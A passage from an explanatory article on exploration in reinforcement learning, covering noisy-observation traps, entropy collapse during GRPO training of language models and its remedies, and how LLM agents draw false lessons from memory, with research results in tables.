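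In a chain of 50 states, this agent tried every possible transition within about 15 episodes. A method with novelty bonuses and another with randomized value functions had each covered only 40 percent after 60 episodes. Shyam and colleagues then added a trap near the start, a state where the agent had an equal chance of staying or moving on, whatever action it took. The agent still explored the chain, but more slowly. Its models had learned from different random outcomes, so they disagreed slightly about the trap, and this disagreement outweighed the weaker signal from the far end of the chain. If one model predicts a 0.6 chance of leaving and another predicts 0.4, the disagreement is 0.03 bits, even though more visits would teach the agent nothing useful.

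The problem was still open in 2025, according to Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. Their own method rewards learning progress, the fall in a model's prediction error after its latest update. Static earns almost nothing, because the model is no better at predicting it afterwards. They compared several methods in a simulated car on a hill, with and without an extra action that froze the car and showed random observations. These are some of the results for the share of the environment covered:

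| What the bonus rewards | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Failure to predict the output of a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Prediction error clearly collapsed, but the lead of learning progress over disagreement is uncertain because it rests on five runs, and the results for learning progress varied by about 15 points. Without noise, disagreement did better than learning progress. Learning progress reached 1,434 of the 2,176 positions in a 3D maze with a noisy wall, and 1,340 when one action triggered random images, more than any other method that Hou and colleagues tested. It could still neglect learnable but hard parts of the environment, since they may show no progress at first and so receive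 no bonus.

*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) instead builds its bonus from learned representations of how states follow one another over time. Its agent covered every state of a 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. This result is encouraging, but a single grid world is weak evidence that the problem is solved.

### Testing every promise

The rules so far assume that the agent can easily calculate with its own beliefs. Agent foundations, a field that studies idealized reasoning agents, also considers agents with limited computing power and environments that contain predictions of the agent. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard of rationality for such agents that includes continued testing.

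In their theory, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for it at each step. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It has to meet two conditions:

1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the recommended action. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

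Suppose the agent takes A and estimates a reward of 0.5, while a hypothesis predicts that B will earn 0.55. The agent has to test this hypothesis repeatedly. B earns 0.6 on average, which beats the prediction by 0.05, so the agent can't justify rejecting the hypothesis. It must raise its own estimate to at least 0.55, and by the first condition its average reward must rise too, which requires taking B. The same holds for any prediction below 0.6, so in the limit the agent takes B almost always. If a hypothesis predicts 0.7, B falls short by 0.1 on average, and the agent may reject the hypothesis while testing it less and less often.

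Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its savings. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again.

The guarantees hold only in the limit. In the paper's example allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. The tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5, the minimum it needs to outbid a hypothesis that reliably promises A's reward. The theory therefore explains why an agent should keep testing but gives no practical schedule for doing so.

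It also evaluates an agent only by the rewards the agent has received, not by regret over rewards it might have received. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 if it chooses the second. An agent that always takes the first option has a regret of 0.5 in every round, yet the second option would give 0 whenever the agent took it. A hypothesis that promises 1 for the second option fails every test, so the agent may reject that hypothesis.

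### Plans that never come due

An environment that predicts the agent's behaviour can also prevent exploration altogether. In the thought experiment Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if he predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. His predictions are always correct. Suppose the situation repeats, the fare is 100, and a traveller left in the desert survives but loses 1,000.

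An agent in the traveller's place decides to explore by refusing to pay the next time it is in town. The driver foresees this and leaves the agent behind. Because the agent never reaches town, it never carries out the plan and never moves on to another one, and it loses 1,000 in every round. This failure is called stuck exploration, and increasing ε in town does not fix it.

The remedy is to schedule exploration by date instead of at the next visit. If a pseudo-random rule tells the agent to refuse in one round out of twenty, it loses 1,000 in those rounds but gets a lift and pays 100 in the others, for an average loss of 145 per round. The agent still never sees what happens when it refuses in town. It arrives only when it is going to pay, and it has to infer from this that someone is predicting its choice. Bounded inductive rationality doesn't remove the problem if the only decision is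 whether to pay in town, because an agent can test a hypothesis only on decisions it faces.

### Matching the rule to the setting

The table is meant for cases where a bad trial does no lasting damage. It also leaves out entropy bonuses, which reward variety in an agent's choices and are common in training game-playing programs, robots and language models.

| Setting | Suitable rule | What to watch |
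|---|---|---|
| Few actions, stable rewards | Upper-confidence bonus with a plain average | Many trials of actions that are only slightly worse |
| Few actions, a reliable model of the rewards | Posterior sampling after a few required trials of each action | Overconfident beliefs, costly draws |
| Rewards that change | Bonus with fading counts, or repeated blocks of trials | A permanent loss from checking |
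| Results within one step, little computing power | ε-greedy with a long memory | Dropping good actions again if the memory is short |
| An overseer who needs proof that the agent tries everything | Blocks of trials at random times within fixed intervals | Equal effort on hopeless actions |
| Rewards that follow a long sequence of actions | One random value function per episode | Poor approximations in large environments |
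| Rare rewards, predictable surroundings | Novelty bonus that fades out | A similarity measure that doesn't fit the task |
| Rare rewards, random distractions | Model disagreement or learning progress | Slower exploration near random outcomes |
| An environment that predicts the agent | Exploration tied to the date | Options the agent can never observe |

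## Keeping exploration alive while training a language model

The exploration rules above need a count, an estimate or a belief for each action. A language model can produce far too many different answers for that, so it explores by drawing each piece of text at random according to its own probabilities. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore take different routes.

On-policy training is an extreme case of learning from recent feedback, because each update uses only the latest batch of the model's own answers, which the training software then discards. Earlier batches still affect the parameters, but the software keeps no record of methods that once worked.

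### Measuring variety

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the entropy of that choice is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens. If four tokens have a probability of 25 percent each, the entropy is 1.39. It falls to 0.94 if the probabilities are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and to 0.17 if they are 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent. If the model always picks the same token, the entropy is 0.

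In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues define policy entropy as the average of this figure over all positions in the model's answers. The average is usually low because most tokens are highly predictable from the text before them. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however".

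### How GRPO scores an answer

For problems with checkable answers, GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, works like this:

1. The current model answers the same question several times, for example eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The software turns each reward into an advantage, which is (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
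4. It raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative one.

If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of two basic limitations of such training. The other is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

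If the model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, the chance that all eight answers fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92 percent, so only about one group in 13 gives a learning signal. At a solution rate of 0.1 percent, it is about one group in 125. Larger groups help, but even with 64 answers and a 1 percent solution rate, 53 percent of groups contain no success, and each group takes eight times as much computing. Questions that the model almost always gets right also yield little, since most groups contain only successes.

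The model risks losing a rare solution when a different solution in the group succeeds. A group with no successes doesn't turn the model away from the rare solution, whereas one bad trip turned the van program away from the river road.

### How alternatives disappear

Suppose a question has two correct methods, X and Y, and one tempting mistake, W. The model uses X in 60 percent of its answers, Y in 5 percent and W in 35 percent. If its answers are sampled in groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups contain no answer that uses Y. Training on those groups raises the probability of X, which takes some probability away from Y because the total must stay at 100 percent.

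Penalizing the mistake, W, can also make Y less likely. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Lowering the probability of W raises the other options' scores in proportion to how likely they already are, so X gains most. By the paper's formula, an update that cuts W from 35 to 26 percent raises X from 60 to 69 percent and lowers Y from 5 to 4.8 percent, although Y is correct and the model never tried it in that group.

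As Y gets rarer, fewer groups contain it. One group in three contains Y when its probability is 5 percent, and one in 13 when it is 1 percent. Rewarded answers gain probability, entropy falls, and the alternatives are sampled too rarely to be rewarded. Wang and colleagues call the result irreversible. Y's probability never reaches zero, but it can become so small that no practical number of samples would include it.

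Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes such a run with a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions using a search tool. Policy entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In a choice between two tokens, the rarer token's probability would fall from about 4.6 to 1.3 percent. The answers within each group became alike, so their rewards did too, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and Verma warns that the reward curve in such cases can look acceptable. This is one practitioner's run on a small budget, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Its entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 within 50 steps, then approached zero.

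Low entropy also seems to make a model's confidence less reliable. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more severely entropy collapses, the worse the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the fall in entropy to the relation between a token's probability and the reward that follows it. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give the relation in a simplified form:

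change in entropy ≈ −(learning rate) × covariance of ln p and advantage

Suppose one token has a probability of 90 percent and another has 10 percent. If the common token leads to more reward, the covariance is positive, so that token becomes even more likely and entropy falls. If the rare token leads to more reward, entropy rises. Yu and colleagues tested a more general version of the formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model), and it correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them. Cui and colleagues also found that a small share of tokens with extreme covariance accounts for the fall in entropy, which suggests that a remedy could leave most of the update unchanged.

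### Comparing the remedies

The oldest remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probabilities spread out. Verma found no setting that worked for a whole run. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, and a large one made the model produce incoherent text. When Xu, Zhao and colleagues kept the bonus at a constant low value, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps.

Asymmetric clipping, also called Clip-higher, lets training on one batch raise a token's probability further. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch, and it stops raising a token's probability once that probability is 20 percent above its value in the model that produced the batch. This limit mainly restrains rare tokens, because a token at 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can never reach its limit of 108 percent. Clip-higher raises the limit on increases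 to 28 percent and leaves the limit on decreases at 20 percent. Verma found that it delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the tokens with extreme covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes large changes to them.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues propose entropy flow control, which estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the decreases in a batch add up to 3 units and the increases to 1, the method halves the first group of updates and multiplies the second by 1.5, so that both come to 1.5 units and entropy should stay level. They compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

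| Method | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests | AIME 2024 problems solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Asymmetric clipping | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| Entropy flow control | 52.4% | 62.4% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. Entropy flow control did best in both columns, but two thirds of its lead over ordinary GRPO comes from making only one update per batch, which doesn't prevent entropy collapse. The remaining lead is small. For each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored highest on these same tests, and the AIME 2024 set has only 30 problems, so 1 point there is less than one problem. They also report that a fixed, very weak correction helps,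 but the baseline scores in that comparison are those of ordinary GRPO. The fixed correction scored 49.8 percent, which is no improvement on the 50.1 percent for one update per batch.

The table also shows that a remedy can raise accuracy without preserving variety. Asymmetric clipping beat ordinary GRPO by 4.3 points in average accuracy but solved slightly fewer AIME problems within 32 attempts.

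Clip-Cov has had mixed results. In Verma's search agent, entropy settled at about 0.73 and drifted down to 0.64 by step 750. He reports gains of 8.4 and 5.6 points on two sets of questions over the last 250 steps, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three and two more correct answers. In a run by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the maximum length and stopped giving a final result. Because almost all answers then failed, nearly every advantage was zero, so further training could not restore its accuracy and only returning to an earlier checkpoint would have helped.

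### Protecting the options the model started with

A support constraint protects options that had high probability under the model before reinforcement learning. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages any departure from the original model's probabilities, including increases in the probability of correct answers. Wang and colleagues intervene only when an answer is wrong. Their method lowers the probability of each token in that answer and raises the combined probability of the original model's eight most likely tokens at that position, excluding the token that appears in the answer.

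They measured accuracy in one attempt and the share of problems solved within many attempts, and averaged each over five mathematics tests. The many-attempt measure allowed 256 attempts per problem on three of the tests and 16 on the other two.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | Many attempts | Llama-3.2-3B, one attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 77.0% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
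| GRPO | 48.7% | 76.6% | 25.1% | 43.8% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 44.5% | 75.1% | 22.0% | 47.0% |
| Support constraint | 50.7% | 78.1% | 25.5% | 47.1% |

The support constraint avoids the loss of accuracy that the KL penalty causes, but on the Llama model it recovered only 3.3 of the 11.3 points that GRPO had lost over many attempts. It also can't protect a solution that depends on a token outside the original model's top eight. When Wang and colleagues fed an untrained model correct solutions step by step, the right next token was outside its top eight 2.5 percent of the time.

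Developers can also reward several attempts together, so that a set of eight counts as a success if any attempt is correct. Raising the solution rate of a hard problem from 1 to 2 percent then raises the set's success rate from 7.7 to 14.9 percent, while raising an easier problem's rate from 50 to 51 percent adds less than 0.1 percentage points. Training therefore focuses more on problems the model rarely solves, but does little to make a method that works half the time reliable. The model still learns nothing from a set in which every attempt fails.

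### Lost errors and lost solutions

All these methods except the last two try to control entropy, but lower entropy isn't always bad. Suppose a model uses two correct methods and makes two kinds of mistake, each in a quarter of its answers. Its entropy over these four outcomes is 1.39. If training removes only the mistakes, entropy falls to 0.69 and every answer is correct. If training instead removes one correct method and one kind of mistake, entropy falls by the same amount, but half the answers are still wrong.

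Yu and colleagues looked for this difference by training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms. The algorithms' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero, yet the larger model's score on one mathematics test still rose from 36 to 71 percent. Wrong answers also had higher entropy than correct ones for every algorithm, so some of the entropy that a remedy preserves may only reflect uncertainty about errors.

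The researchers then grouped correct answers by solution method and measured how much of the original variety of methods remained. Every algorithm lost some variety, keeping between 84 and almost 100 percent. Models that kept more variety tended to solve more problems within 64 attempts. GTPO kept the least and also solved the fewest, with the larger model solving 89.6 percent, compared with 94.8 percent before training. Near-zero entropy was therefore still a useful warning, even though accuracy on a single attempt looked good. Each algorithm was trained only once at each model size, and the link between variety and problems solved rests on only five or six algorithms.

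*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reverses the entropy bonus by rewarding only low entropy, without checking any answers. If this improves reasoning, as the title claims, entropy can fall mostly because the model makes fewer errors. Designers should therefore track the number of distinct correct methods and the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, along with total entropy.

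### When an agent gets stuck partway through a task

An agent that asks questions or uses tools can also get stuck within a single task. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, study tasks where the agent must gather missing information, such as guessing a hidden number from feedback on earlier guesses. They define a belief trap region as a set of beliefs from which further steps don't, on average, bring the agent closer to the truth. An agent in this region tends to repeat itself or ask useless questions until the task ends.

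Useless questions can make training penalize the good ones that came before them. Some algorithms credit an action with the sum of changes in the estimated chance of success from that action onwards. Suppose three good questions raise that chance from 20 to 50 percent. The agent then enters a belief trap and asks ten useless questions, each of which lowers the chance by 4 points. The sum for the first question is 30 − 40, or −10 points, even before counting the final failure, so training makes the agent less likely to ask the good questions. With seven useless questions, the sum would have been +2 points. GRPO has a similar problem, because every action in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage.

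Zou and colleagues cut training episodes short when the agent seemed stuck. In the number game, they stopped when a guess contradicted earlier feedback. In a task about identifying hidden circuits, they stopped after three questions in a row that ruled out no candidates. They tried this with GRPO and two related algorithms, PPO and GSPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Task and algorithm | Untrained model | Ordinary training | Training with episodes cut short |
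|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing numbers, GRPO | 20.9% | 61.3% | 91.4% |
| Identifying circuits, PPO | 12.5% | 61.7% | 77.8% |
| Recommending films, GRPO | 27.7% | 12.0% | 32.7% |
| Recommending films, GSPO | 27.7% | 14.7% | 55.7% |

In the film task, ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start. These gains are among the largest, and several others were under 4 points. The film task also had extra help, because the stopping rule compared the agent's estimate of the user's tastes with the true answer. A designer without that answer would need another sign that the agent is stuck.

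Cutting episodes short can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how early the cut comes. In the circuit task, ending episodes at random with a 10 percent chance per step raised accuracy from 61.7 to 69 percent, which suggests that long endings were doing harm. With a 50 percent chance, accuracy fell to 13.2 percent because most episodes ended before the agent had learned much.

### Whether training adds abilities or narrows them

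*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. These results suggest that training helps a model find its existing solutions more reliably but loses some of the rare ones. For example, a base model that solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training removes the rare method, the trained model may fail all 256 times.

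Later results support the narrowing claim, but the size of the loss varies greatly. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 11.3 points for the Llama model and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Counting successes over many attempts is also a flawed measure on AIME, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right answer within 256 attempts on 23 percent of problems, so some of the base models' rare successes may be luck.

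Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked which of a trained model's choices produce its gains. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. Training had raised single-attempt accuracy from 10 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing about 4 percent of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, about nine tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model start its answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, produced about a third of the gain by itself.

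The combination also kept more variety, solving 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model. Mixing whole answers from the two models in a proportion that gave the same single-attempt accuracy did no better than the trained model. These comparisons use equal numbers of attempts, but each attempt by the combination requires running both models.

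This result fits the view that the base model already had most of the necessary skills, since it wrote 96 percent of the text. But the inserted tokens changed what came after them, and answers became almost twice as long. Choosing where to insert tokens, and which ones, may itself be an ability that training added. Another test by Zhang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the narrowing view, which is that training only makes likely answers likelier. If that were true, making the base model's likely answers likelier without training should give similar results. They sampled from the base model with a method designed to raise each answer's probability to the fourth power, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. With this method, the base model solved 9.6 percent of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt, compared with 23.1 percent for the trained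 model. The test used one configuration and limited the length of answers, so a better sampler might narrow the gap.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of the base model if it presents problems in a suitable order. Standard training can't do this reliably, because the problems that most need a new method produce no reward. The paper proposes testing whether problems that the base model failed to solve become solvable with the same large number of attempts. Order could matter because it can affect how often a group of attempts includes a success. If practice on easier problems raises the solution rate on a harder one from 1 to 10 percent, the share of groups of eight attempts without a success falls from 92 to 43 percent, and GRPO can begin to reinforce the solution.

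## Preventing false lessons in agents that learn from context or memory

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but an agent built on the model can still learn from what it reads. Before each choice, the model reads a limited amount of text, called the context window, which can include the results of earlier choices. Some agents also write a lesson in a memory file after a task and read it before later tasks.

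Recent results can gain extra weight because of where they appear in that text. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites research showing that language models react strongly to the latest outcomes they read. When a record outgrows the context window, the software usually cuts the oldest entries, which works like a fixed window over recent rewards. If the software keeps a larger archive, it retrieves only a few entries for each task, often the most similar ones. An agent that reads five past attempts before each task has an effective memory of five attempts, even if its archive holds thousands.

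A written lesson can remain after the results behind it have dropped out of the context. For example, the agent may still read "never use this tool" but no longer see that the advice was based on failures during a single afternoon.

### Settling after a few results

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two other agents. One answered correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.5. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. They ran the test 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5, models released between 2023 and 2025. In many runs the agent settled on one peer, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the questions.

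A greedy agent that tried each peer once would produce the same pattern, and in 20 percent of runs it would immediately settle on the worse peer. But the test is so short that some wrong choices are unavoidable, and even an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time. The wrong choices are therefore weaker evidence of exploration failure than the fact that the agents stopped comparing the peers so early.

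Making the model's output more random doesn't fix this. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets 100 times per run, with 200 runs per condition. They varied the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of the model's possible outputs more even when raised. When both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time, the models at the lowest temperature chose the same planet at least 80 percent of the time in 90 to 97 percent of runs. The models almost always started with the planet named first, and they switched after only 3 to 9 percent of failures.

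The way temperature changes the odds explains part of this. Suppose a model gives one planet a probability of 99.9 percent, or odds of 999 to 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the odds to their square root, about 32 to 1, so the model still picks the other planet only 3 percent of the time. Those rare choices also don't depend on how much the model knows about that planet.

Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the choices with a simple learner that had a step size and a second number for how strictly it picked the option with the higher estimate. The step sizes were low, between 0.09 and 0.33, and the strictness was close to the maximum the researchers allowed, except for Gemini-2.5 at the highest temperature. At that temperature, when one planet gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, Gemini-2.5 switched planets after half its failures and a third of its successes,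 and its reward fell from about 74 to 50. Most of the loss came from choosing the worse planet in a third of trials. The researchers blame invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 percent of its responses.

The good scores at lower temperatures are also somewhat suspect, because the better planet was always named first and the models tended to start with the first option. Designers should shuffle the order of the options, both in tests and in use.

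### What an action's name suggests

Option names also bias exploration, because a language model has associations with them before it sees any reward. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In a farming version, the options were fields labelled with random codes or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The words either matched the rewards or had "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives the reward each model lost, as a share of what it would lose by always picking the worst field.

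| Model | Random codes | Matching labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 3% | 71% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47% | 3% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 15% | 15% | 17% |

The rewards in these runs had no randomness, so trying each field once would have revealed the best one. An upper-confidence rule, which can't read labels, also lost 15 percent. Gemini did well here but lost 56 percent in a clothing task with misleading descriptions. The models were small or medium-sized, with ten runs per condition, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

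Subtracting 100 from every reward made the models explore much more, although it left the ranking of the options unchanged. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a reward against the scale they expect from their training text. If so, a model would settle for a first reward of 25 but try other options if that reward were shifted to −75. Replacing names with neutral codes removes accurate associations as well as misleading ones, so it suits cases where the names are arbitrary or untrustworthy.

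### Too little response to feedback, or too much

The planet experiments suggest that language models respond too little to feedback, but Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that they respond too much in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They had GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 search seven datasets for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions. These models were at or near the frontier in early 2026, but newer ones have since appeared. In each of ten rounds, the model picked three to ten candidates and saw how they performed.

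The researchers measured overreaction using a property of rational belief. A rational agent can't predict the direction in which its next result will move its estimate, because if it expected the estimate to rise, it should have raised it already. Another model read the agents' reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient was to belong to the best candidate. High beliefs tended to fall and low ones to rise by more than they should have, so the agents were drawing too much from each new batch. The first batch moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones.

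The agents nevertheless explored little. They mentioned exploration in their reasoning 92 percent of the time, but chose candidates close to those already listed in the context, a tendency Akke and colleagues call context-stickiness. The agents' choices were no more novel when they stated a stronger aim to explore, and telling them to explore changed none of the study's measures.

Giving the agents a tool that fitted a statistical model to the data and reported its uncertainty closed about half the gap to standard exploration rules. When the list of past results was also removed from the context, so that the agents could learn from the data only through the tool, they sought uncertain candidates about as much as Thompson sampling does. This removed the exploration failure but did not clearly improve performance, perhaps because some of the datasets reward searching near good candidates. The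 result also doesn't show that deleting an agent's history would help on its own, because these agents still had the tool.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. An agent can overreact to its first results and then hardly test anything else, as the van program did after one 70-minute trip. The studies also measured different things. Wang, Ward and Zhang inferred a step size from choices between two options, which change only when a belief has moved far enough to reverse them. Akke and colleagues measured the beliefs themselves, in searches over 301 to 159,129 candidates. The planet task allowed only a one-token answer, with no written reasoning, and didn't draw on anything the model already knew, whereas the chemistry task encouraged both reasoning and the use of background knowledge.

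Akke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues that also fits this account. In that study, shuffling the experimental results among the candidates made little difference to performance. This could mean the models ignored feedback, but a context-sticky model would also keep searching in the same neighbourhood, because shuffling leaves the same candidates in the context. Nobody has yet run the same models on both kinds of task, so it remains uncertain which difference matters most.

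### A lesson from bad luck

Writing lessons adds another step at which chance can mislead an agent. Nakayashiki isolated this step in a preregistered study. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent had two tools for a routine job. A log covered 180 to 365 past runs of each tool, in which the better tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the worse one 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted run, the agent used the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about this run. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

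If a tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure should hardly matter, because it lowers the success rate only from 85 to 84.6 percent. Across eleven models, all current in October 2026, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4 percent when they saw the same failure but read an irrelevant note instead. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons.

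Nakayashiki tested two changes to the standard instruction for writing lessons. One added a note asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand. The other used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and let the model report that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the six most affected models chose the worse tool. After the irrelevant note, Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 4.3 percent of the time and the other five never did.

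| Model | Standard lesson | Neutral wording | With added note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

Over all eleven models, the note reduced the rate to 7.5 percent and the neutral wording to 3.1 percent. Neither helped every model.

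Some of the switches may have been reasonable. Most of the effect came from settings where the log had no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure might have meant that the tool was broken. With that statement in the log, the lesson raised the rate by about 4 points instead of 18. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect, so in this test bad luck misled the models more than good luck did, as in the hot stove effect. The study covers only one lesson and one later choice. Deployed agents may have no reliable log to check a lesson against, and they may write further lessons based on the first.

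### The self-confirmation trap

A false lesson can stop an agent from taking a good action. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails, so it never makes the call again.

A false lesson can also make an agent repeat a bad action. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi et al., 2026) describes an agent that changes travel bookings. The agent tries to pay for a change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid, so the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and saves advice to reorder them and try again. The next agent to read this advice attempts the same forbidden payment. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that recommends or excuses it instead of an accurate record of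 the failure.

These agents do see new failures, but they can explain each one away. *Honest Lying* (2026) reports this pattern in agents that reflect on each failed attempt before trying again. In simulated household tasks, the repetitiveness of an agent's reflections had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of attempts it needed. Hard tasks could produce the same correlation, since they cause more failures to reflect on. Better evidence is that agents without memory solved some tasks that they failed when they could read their own reflections.

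Deleting a false lesson may not end its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the lesson shapes the agent's actions, the software saves a record of those actions, and a model may later derive the same false lesson from that record. They call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a statistical association between older and newer lessons, so they haven't shown how often it happens.

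### Execute, distill, verify

Zhu and colleagues propose separating the agents that do the work from the one that draws the lesson. Their design, Execute–Distill–Verify, has four steps:

1. Two different models each attempt the same task twice from the start, without seeing each other's work.
2. A third model, which didn't attempt the task, compares the four records with the task's rules and the system's feedback. It picks the best attempt, contrasts it with the others and proposes lessons, each with the conditions under which it applies.
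3. The first two models separately review every proposed lesson against the same evidence. One rejection is enough to exclude a lesson.
4. The software stores the approved lessons and then freezes the memory. A single model uses it for later tasks.

In the booking example, one of the other attempts might pay by credit card and succeed. The third model could then identify the payment method as the problem.

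Three human annotators checked stored lessons from customer service tasks in online retail without knowing which method had produced each lesson. The table gives the share of lessons that presented an error as correct and the success rate on new tasks in three service areas.

| Source of lessons | Lessons endorsing an error | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% |
| Agent reflects on its own attempt | 22% | 76.5% |
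| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts by one model | 11% | 81.1% |
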